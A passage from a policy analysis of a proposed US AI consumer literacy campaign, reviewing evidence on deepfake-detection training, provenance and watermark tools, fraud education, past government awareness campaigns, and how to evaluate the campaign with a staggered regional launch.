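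People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they can spot fakes. In the voice test by Ivory and colleagues, listeners' confidence in an answer did not indicate whether it was right. On average, participants in the study by Xue and colleagues predicted their own scores well but ranked themselves almost 13 places too high out of 100. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher were more overconfident, and people who were too sure about a clip were more willing to share it. These are correlations, but they are a reason not to tell people that a short lesson has made them good at spotting fakes.

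### What training achieves

The most encouraging trial is the one by Geissler and colleagues, who randomly assigned 1,200 people in the United States to a control group or one of five short lessons:

- written tips on common flaws in AI-generated images
- the same tips with example pictures
- a game about finding the flaws
- practice at telling real from fake, with feedback
- an explanation of how image generators work

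Everyone then judged 15 images, and judged a different set two weeks later. The lessons improved people's ability to recognize fake images by as much as 13 percentage points. Distrust of real images did not rise significantly, although the test meant to rule out such a rise was inconclusive. A government website could host all five lessons cheaply, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after two weeks, so people would probably need to take the lesson repeatedly.

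Other trials suggest that some of the apparent gain comes from people becoming more suspicious. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people five minutes of training on flaws such as badly drawn hair or a tooth in the middle of the mouth. Ordinary participants who had the training spotted 51% of fake faces, compared with 31% for a separate untrained group. This difference doesn't by itself show that training made people better at telling fake faces from real ones, because anyone can catch more fakes by answering "fake" more often.

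Gray's team checked for this by showing other participants a real face and a fake one side by side and asking which was fake. General suspicion doesn't help on this test, because exactly one of the two faces is always fake. Untrained people chose correctly 42% of the time and trained people 48%, which is still no better than chance. The gain from training was six points, down from 20. "Super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, reached 64% with training, but there are too few of them for a national campaign to depend on.

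In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) measured whether training made people more likely to mistake real faces for fakes. They randomly divided 184 people, most of them under 35, into two groups. Halfway through the test, one group learned to examine a face part by part, starting with the ears and eyes, and to look for flaws such as distorted glasses. The other group could take a five-minute coffee break. Afterward, the trained group recognized 79% of the fake faces, compared with 58% for the untrained group, but only 63% of the real faces, compared with 78%. Overall accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with training, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

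Nearly all the improvement came from images made by one older type of generator. The trained group caught 63% of these, and the other group caught 24%. Both groups caught more than 90% of the fakes from a newer system. The test included few images of each kind, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the worry that people learn the flaws of a particular generator, which its successor won't have.

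### When better detection makes things worse

Half the faces in the coffee-break trial were fake, but most pictures people see in ordinary life are real, so the same detection rates would produce a different mix of errors. Suppose one person from each group sees 100 images, 10 of them fake, and performs as their group did after the break.

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, out of 10 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
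| Fakes missed | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Real images called fake, out of 90 | 19.8 | 33.3 |
| Total mistakes | 24.0 | 35.4 |
| Share of "fake" verdicts that are right | 23% | 19% |

With training, people would catch about two more fakes per 100 images but mistake more than 13 additional real images for fakes. Because real images outnumber fakes nine to one, a 2.3-point rise in the false-alarm rate would cancel the trained group's 21-point gain in spotting fakes, and the actual rise was 15 points. People may become less suspicious when fakes are rare, so the example probably overstates the harm, but false alarms would have to fall a long way before training reduced the total number of mistakes.

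On these figures, however, training is still worthwhile if missing a fake does more than about six times as much harm as doubting something real. Requests for money easily meet that condition, since a false alarm leads to an unnecessary phone call, while a missed scam can wipe out someone's savings. News footage may not, because a person who dismisses a genuine video of a flood could stay in its path, and a politician caught on camera benefits if voters have learned to assume that anything could be AI. The campaign should therefore encourage much more suspicion of payment requests than of images and video in general.

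### What the technical tools can do

The bill's requirement on AI-generated media covers provenance information and guidance on tools, as well as looking for flaws. Three kinds of tool are relevant, but none lets a consumer confirm that an unlabeled picture is real.

Content Credentials, an industry standard for signed provenance records, lets a camera or editing program attach a history to a file. The camera or program computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The record is good evidence of where a file came from, but not that the scene was genuine, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged event or of another screen. Taking a screenshot discards the record, many websites remove it when someone uploads a file, and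 scammers have no reason to attach one. The tool is most useful to a newspaper or an agency that wants to prove a picture is its own.

*Watermarks.* The company that runs a generator can hide a pattern in its output by slightly altering pixels or favoring certain words. Software designed to detect the pattern can later check for it. Google's SynthID works this way. Unlike an attached record, the pattern can survive a screenshot, but heavy editing or rewriting can weaken it. A larger problem is that each detector generally looks for one company's watermark, and a criminal can use a generator that adds none. Geissler and colleagues note that many deepfake images have neither a watermark nor enough other embedded information to identify them. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that AI made something, but the absence of one doesn't prove that it was made without AI.

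Detection software learns statistical differences between real and generated media from large numbers of examples, then scores new files. It tends to fail on fakes unlike those examples. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, AI models specially trained for detection identified 70.5% of videos generated from text alone, 42.7% of those generated from a given first frame, and 28.3% of those generated from given first and last frames.

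Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* had the opposite difficulty, doing best on videos animated from a still image and worst on those made from text. The two studies used different videos, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people and software may miss different fakes. In *Is this real?*, people beat an algorithm at detecting deepfake videos but struggled with still images. Using both people and software could help a newsroom, but it is a lot to ask of someone scrolling on a phone.

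Consumers also have to judge the companies that sell AI detectors. The FTC took action against Workado for misrepresenting the accuracy of its detector for AI-written text. The company had advertised 98% accuracy, but the commission's complaint put it at 53% on general-purpose text. If Commerce recommended detectors by name, it would need to test them first and keep testing them.

Detection technology doesn't help much during a scam call. Barrington and colleagues point out that it mostly works on recordings after the call, and that software monitoring every call live would raise privacy problems.

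### Spotting the fake or checking the request

Calling back lets people check a call without having to decide whether the voice is real. A scammer who has cloned a daughter's voice normally can't answer her phone. If the call was genuine, checking takes only a minute or two. A family can also agree on a code word in advance, in case the daughter doesn't pick up.

People who phone to check a suspicious message need to get the number from somewhere else. Some of the costliest imposter scams of 2025 began with fake security alerts that seemed to come from banks and persuaded people to move money to "protect" it, according to Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025*. Someone who checks by calling the number in the alert reaches the scammer, so "call the number on the back of your card" is better advice than "check with your bank." Criminals sometimes take over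 a victim's phone number, but the FBI received only 971 complaints about this in 2025.

Geissler and colleagues object that verification, such as searching the web for an image's original source, takes time and effort that people won't spend on every suspicious picture. This is a good objection for a social media feed with hundreds of images, but a weak one for demands for money, which most people receive rarely enough to check every time.

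Calling back does little against the investment scams that cause most of the reported AI losses. A victim who has chatted with a supposed adviser for weeks may not have, or want, an independent number to call. The equivalent check is to look up the adviser and firm in an official register, such as BrokerCheck, before sending anything. A campaign would have to teach this separately, because someone who has learned to distrust urgent phone calls may not suspect a patient, friendly investor online.

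### What fraud lessons and "inoculation" can do

*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, a 2022 paper by Burke and colleagues, tested short online lessons in text and video. The lessons made people less susceptible to fraudulent investment offers, and the effect lasted at least three months, but only for people who received a reminder. This is better evidence for the campaign than the image tests because the researchers measured how people responded to an offer rather than whether they could identify a fake. The need for a reminder also favors repeating a few warnings over producing a large library of material that people read once.

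Older people who have already lost money to scams are a harder but important audience because scammers often target them again. In 2014, Scheibe and colleagues tested telephone warnings on past fraud victims. Two or four weeks after the warning, a research assistant with telemarketing experience called them with a mock scam. People who had been warned were less likely to accept it outright, even if the warning had described a different scam. A warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals but lost some of its effect over time, while a warning about a different scam kept its effect. Commerce could therefore combine warnings about the latest scams with general rules that still help when the scams change.

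This is close to what the bill means by "inoculate." The word comes from research that the psychologist William McGuire began in the 1960s. He found that people resist persuasion better if they have first seen a weakened version of the argument and a rebuttal, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Researchers now apply the idea to misinformation by showing people a harmless example of a manipulative technique or explaining how it works. A radio spot about fraud might play part of a scam call and point out the urgency, the demand for secrecy and the request for gift cards.

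Geissler and colleagues doubt that this is enough for deepfake images, because knowing why people spread fakes doesn't help anyone recognise one. This matters less for scams. AI has made the voices and messages more convincing, but the scammer still needs the victim to pay quickly and tell nobody, and people can learn to notice those demands without examining the voice.

Inoculation can also produce false alarms. In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed experiments with games meant to inoculate players against fake news, and found that players had mainly become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. Some other tests, including one that Geissler and colleagues cite, found that inoculation did not reduce people's belief in accurate information. The campaign could reduce the risk by including genuine bank messages and charity appeals among its examples, so that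 people also practice accepting real ones.

The experiments by Burke and Scheibe did not involve cloned voices, and people may find it much harder to follow a rule when the caller sounds like their own child. Commerce could test this before paying for a national advertisement. It could recruit older volunteers who agree to receive mock scam calls at some point in the following months, and teach half of them to hang up and dial the number they know. It could then phone everyone with a relative's cloned voice, used with the relative's permission, and compare how many people in each group do this.

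## Do government awareness campaigns change behaviour, and would this one's measures show it?

Government campaigns can change what people do, but usually only by a few percentage points. They tend to do better when they ask for a specific action and make it easier to take. The bill's fraud warnings could do both, but its general lessons about AI don't call for any single action. The measures the bill requires would show how many people saw the campaign and liked it. They probably wouldn't show whether the campaign changed anything unless the Commerce Department started it later in some regions than in others.

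### An anti-smoking campaign that worked

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, launched Tips From Former Smokers in 2012. Its television ads showed people living with the effects of smoking, including a man with a hole in his throat where his larynx had been. The ads encouraged smokers to call 1-800-QUIT-NOW for free help.

Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, used 35,275 survey responses from 9,653 smokers between 2012 and 2018. Advertising varied between television markets and over time, so the researchers could check whether more smokers tried to quit where and when there was more of it. The average amount of advertising while the campaign was running, enough for a typical viewer to see an ad about 12 times in three months, raised the share of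 smokers who had recently tried to quit by 3.9 percentage points, from a base of about 32.5%.

The researchers credited the campaign with 16.4 million attempts to quit smoking, of which about one million, or 6%, lasted at least a year. Counting attempts alone would have made the campaign look about 16 times as successful as it was at getting people to stop smoking.

The researchers worked for the CDC and its contractor RTI International, so they weren't independent of the campaign. The same two organizations checked the result against a separate telephone survey of 357,180 smokers. *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign* (Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues, 2019) estimated that 54.8% of smokers with no exposure to the ads tried to quit in a given year. The figure was mostly 56% to 57% in markets with heavier advertising and 59.3% at the highest level, but only 1,062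 people were in that last group.

A 2013 test gives firmer evidence. The CDC randomly chose 67 of 190 local media markets to receive three times the standard amount of advertising. In those markets, 38.8% of smokers tried to quit, compared with 34.9% elsewhere. The random choice makes it unlikely that smokers in those markets were already more eager to quit.

The anti-smoking ad campaign went off the air around September 2025. Calls to Quit for Life, which runs quitlines in 19 states, fell by 25% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026). This fits earlier RTI findings, reported by CBS News, that calls rose when the ads ran and fell when they stopped. But the government had also closed the CDC's smoking office and cut money for state programs, so the missing ads may explain only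 part of the drop.

### An anti-drug campaign that did not

Congress provided more than $1.2 billion between 1998 and 2004 for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which mainly aimed to keep young people from starting to use marijuana and other drugs. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) followed a national sample through four rounds of home interviews, with 8,117 participants in the first and 5,126 in the last.

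Most of the study's analyses found no effect, and a few suggested the opposite of what the campaign intended. Young people who had seen more of the ads by the third round were slightly more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth. The association was 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the margin of error only just excluded a result below zero. This is weak evidence of harm, but the study gives no reason to think the campaign helped.

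GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review of the official evaluation, reports that young people remembered more of the ads over time, had good impressions of them and could identify their messages. But the ads may have made drug use seem normal, since young people who saw more of them came to think that more of their peers used marijuana. The White House drug policy office, which ran the campaign, objected that the evaluation was badly suited to measuring the campaign's impact and that the ads had since changed. GAO considered the evaluation sound and suggested that Congress limit funding until the office had credible evidence of a campaign that worked.

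An AI campaign could make a similar mistake. An ad about how many people paste medical records into chatbots might make the habit seem normal. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found that messages about what other people do have a small beneficial effect on health behavior on average, but that harmful effects are possible. An ad showing someone removing personal details before pasting the records would be safer.

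### What made the difference

The anti-drug campaign ran for years and its audience remembered the ads, so lack of exposure is a poor explanation for its failure. A clearer difference is that Tips gave smokers a number they could call that day for counseling and often nicotine gum or patches. The anti-drug campaign mostly asked young people who didn't use drugs to stay off them. Many smokers also already wanted to quit, which made them an easier audience.

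Two campaigns can't show which of these differences mattered most, so reviews of many campaigns are useful. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns* (Snyder, Hamilton and colleagues, 2004) found that US health campaigns changed the behavior of about 8% of the population on average. *Mass Media Health Communication Campaigns Combined with Health-Related Product Distribution* (Robinson, Tansil and colleagues) reviewed 22 studies of campaigns that also gave away or discounted products such as bicycle helmets and nicotine patches. The Community Guide's *Physical Activity* covers 16 studies of media campaigns that encouraged exercise without other support.

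| Type of campaign | Typical change, in percentage points | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by enforcement, such as fines for not wearing a seat belt | 17 | Snyder and colleagues |
| With free or discounted products | 8.4 | Robinson and colleagues |
| To start a new behavior, without enforcement | 5 | Snyder and colleagues |
| To encourage exercise, through media alone | 3.4 | The Community Guide |
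| To prevent a behavior | 3 | Snyder and colleagues |
| To stop a behavior, without enforcement | 3 | Snyder and colleagues |

The reviews cover different subjects and calculate their averages differently, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the two largest figures come from campaigns that combined a message with penalties or free products, and the AI campaign would have neither. Three to five points is a reasonable guess for the gain from teaching a simple rule, such as hanging up and calling back. Even that may be optimistic on a small budget, since the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of federal tobacco campaigns at more than $100 million a year.

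The campaign could make up for some of this by pairing its warnings with a service. A radio spot could end with the number of an existing fraud helpline, so someone who had just received a strange call could ask a person about it. The bill doesn't require this, but its partnership provisions would allow it.

Beliefs are usually easier to change than behavior. Six studies in *Effectiveness of vaping prevention campaign messages on cognitive and behaviorally proximal outcomes*, with 3,641 participants in total, found that the messages raised adolescents' perception of vaping's risks by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. This doesn't show that fewer of them vaped. An AI campaign could likewise make people more aware of cloned voices without getting them to check who is calling.

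### The switch to digital television

The Commerce Department has helped the public prepare for a change in technology before. Congress ordered full-power television stations to end analog broadcasts on 17 February 2009. People who watched through an antenna on an older set would need a converter box, a new television or a subscription service. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, offered every household up to two $40 coupons toward converter boxes, which cost from $40 to a little over $90.

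Most of the government's money went to the coupons. Congress originally provided $1.5 billion, of which NTIA could spend no more than $5 million on consumer education, according to NTIA's *Outside the Box* (2010). Broadcasters and cable companies supplied most of the publicity, which they valued at more than $1.4 billion, as GAO's *Digital Television Transition* (2008) reports. That is over 50 times the $26 million a year that a medium-sized AI campaign might cost.

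Coupon requests rose quickly as the deadline approached. About 14 million households relied entirely on an antenna. According to NTIA, 6.4 million of them had requested coupons six months before the deadline, and 11 million had done so two months before it. By early January, the number had reached 12.6 million. The program then ran out of money and started a waiting list, as eWeek's *Feds Tapped Out of DTV Coupons* reported. Congress postponed the switch to 12 June and added $650 million for coupons, administration and consumer education.

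The audience research company Nielsen estimated that 6.5 million households were completely unready for the switch to digital television in January 2009, and 2.5 million just after it happened in June. People requested 64.1 million $40 coupons for converter boxes and used 34.9 million, or 54%, according to KSL's *Digital TV converter box program complete*. Some households probably ordered two and needed only one, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a request as proof that someone is ready.

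It is hard to tell how much the government's own outreach contributed. NTIA and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, concentrated on 45 areas with many antenna users or other vulnerable groups. By June 2008, about 9% of households in those areas had requested coupons, about the same share as elsewhere. The outreach may have had no effect, or it may have raised requests that would otherwise have been lower, since the agencies had chosen the areas for their difficulties.

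GAO also found that some partner organizations had very little money to spread the message, and that one group on NTIA's list had never agreed to do so. The AI campaign would have the same funding problem if it relied on libraries and charities without paying them.

The television program shows that Commerce can manage a large consumer effort, but it had three advantages that the AI campaign would lack. Affected viewers who did nothing would lose their picture on a fixed date, most could solve the problem with one purchase, and the government paid much of the price.

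### What financial education suggests

Financial education is probably a closer match for "AI consumer literacy," because it also tries to help people make better decisions about complicated products. In 2014 Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer pooled 201 studies and found that financial education accounted for only about 0.1% of the differences in people's financial behavior. The effects were weaker in low-income groups and faded over time. Even courses with many hours of teaching had negligible effects after 20 months.

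Later randomized trials were more encouraging. In 2022 Kaiser, Lusardi, Menkhoff and Urban analyzed 76 experiments with more than 160,000 participants. On average, financial education improved knowledge by about 0.2 standard deviations and behavior by about 0.1. The improvement in behavior would move an average person from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

These results are closer than they sound. If half the people in a study receive lessons, an effect that explains 0.1% of the differences equals about 0.06 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.1 standard deviations explains about 0.25%. The later estimate is larger and rests on better evidence, but it is still small. It also comes mostly from courses and similar programs, which give people far more instruction than a 30-second advertisement.

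Fernandes and colleagues recommended "just-in-time" education, which reaches people just before they make a particular decision. For the AI campaign, that might mean persuading banks to show its warning when a customer sends a large payment to a new account. A customer who saw the same advice on television eight months earlier might well have forgotten it.

### Finland's AI course

Elements of AI, a free online course from Finland, is one of the best-known national efforts to teach the public about AI. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched it in 2018 to teach the basics to 1% of Finns, about 55,000 people. Finland later offered the course across the European Union, and more than a million people worldwide have signed up.

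Many people who sign up for an online course never finish it. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente found in 2019 that only about 3% of participants in free online courses from Harvard and MIT had completed theirs in the most recent year studied. To complete Elements of AI, students must do at least 90% of the exercises and get at least half right, but an engineer who already knew the material could pass without learning anything. To measure learning, the organizers would have to test people before and after the course, and preferably also test a similar group who hadn't taken it yet.

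The students also chose to take a course on AI. A 75-year-old who has never thought about voice cloning is unlikely to enroll, so even excellent results would be weak evidence about the people the bill's fraud warnings are for. Commerce could offer a course like this to people who want more detail, but it shouldn't use enrollment as evidence of national AI literacy.

### The bill's four indicators

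The anti-drug campaign is a good test of the bill's four measures: reach, engagement, adoption of best practices and satisfaction. It would have scored well on reach, because its audience remembered the ads, and on satisfaction, because they liked them. Its failure would have shown up only in a measure of behavior.

Engagement is a useful measure when it leads directly to help, as a call to a quitline does. Visits to a web page about AI are weaker evidence of changed behaviour, because the visitors may already be careful or may leave after ten seconds. A website that is hard to use could also produce more clicks than a good one.

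Adoption of best practices is the most valuable of the four, but the department could easily measure it badly. If an ad tells people to call back on a known number, many will later say in a survey that they would, whether or not they would do it under pressure. Mock scam calls to volunteers would be a better test but more expensive, so the department might use them for a small group and surveys for everyone else.

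None of the four indicators directly tests knowledge, although improving AI consumer literacy is one of the campaign's two purposes. The Secretary could add one that does without a change in the law, because under the bill the evaluation "shall include" the four measures, which leaves room for others. The bill also defines a key performance indicator as a number that demonstrates how well an initiative achieves its objectives, and it would be hard to demonstrate better literacy without testing what people understand.

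A short quiz like the one in the Rutgers survey would cost little to add, but it shouldn't replace the behavioral measure, because knowledge improved about twice as much as behavior in the financial education trials.

Many people would most want the campaign to reduce fraud losses, but the national total is a poor way to judge whether it worked. Preventing just 3% of the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 would save about $27 million, enough to fund a medium-sized campaign for a year. Nobody could detect an effect that small in the national figures, because reported losses from all internet crime rose 26% in a single year. If the campaign encouraged more victims to report fraud, reported losses might also rise even as actual losses fell.

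### Why baseline data isn't enough

The bill rightly requires baseline data. The anti-drug evaluation had none from before the campaign, so the researchers couldn't compare young people's attitudes and drug use with those at the start. GAO concluded that this did not invalidate the evaluation, but only because the researchers had interviewed the same people repeatedly and carefully matched those who had seen more ads with similar people who had seen fewer. The evaluation contracts cost $42.7 million, almost a third of the $130 million estimate for five years of a campaign like this one.

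Even with a baseline, a before-and-after comparison could mislead Congress. Marijuana use among young people fell from 2002 to 2004, while the anti-drug ads were running, but the evaluation found no evidence that the ads caused the decline.

The same could happen with AI scams. This table gives invented figures for the share of adults who would hang up and call back if a relative phoned to ask for money.

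| Invented example | Before | One year later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with the campaign | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Regions still waiting for it | 41% | 50% | 9 points |
| Estimated effect of the campaign | | | 3 points |

If the department surveyed only the regions with the campaign, it would report a 12-point gain. But the share also rose by nine points in regions without the campaign, perhaps because banks sent out warnings or a famous actor lost money to a cloned voice. Subtracting that rise leaves a gain of three points. Robinson and colleagues used the same subtraction to compare the studies in their review.

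A before-and-after comparison can also make a useful campaign look harmful. If scammers became much more persuasive during the year, the share might fall everywhere, but less in regions with the campaign.

### How a staggered launch would work

Commerce could create a fair comparison by starting the advertising at different times in different places. Nielsen divides the United States into about 210 television markets, which the department could randomly sort into three groups of 70. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the schedule might look like this:

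| Date | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Baseline survey, then ads start | Baseline survey | Baseline survey |
| January 2028 | Ads continue | Ads start | No ads yet |
| June 2028 | Second survey | Second survey | Second survey, then ads start |

By June 2028 the first group would have had a year of advertising, the second about six months and the third none. The department could estimate the campaign's effect and see whether the extra months helped. It would have early results around the time its first report to Congress was due.

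The surveys would have to be large. In the invented example, surveying 1,000 people per group each time would give a margin of error of about six points either way, twice the size of the effect. The department would need about 8,500 people in each of the two groups, both before and after the campaign, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of three points. That is roughly 34,000 interviews, close to the number of responses in the main Tips study. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce the number needed, while differences between local markets would increase it. Detecting a six-point effect would take about a quarter as many interviews.

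S. 1699 seems to allow this, because it doesn't require the ads to start everywhere at once. The website could open to the whole country on the first day. Some people in the waiting regions would see it or hear about the campaign from relatives, which would make the measured effect somewhat smaller than the real one.

The main objection is that people in the third group would wait a year for warnings that might protect their savings. Members of Congress from those areas would probably complain. But a campaign with no new money may not be able to afford national advertising in its first year, and choosing the first regions at random is at least as fair as choosing them by influence. If the delay were still unacceptable, Commerce could copy the CDC's 2013 test by running some ads everywhere and more in randomly chosen markets.
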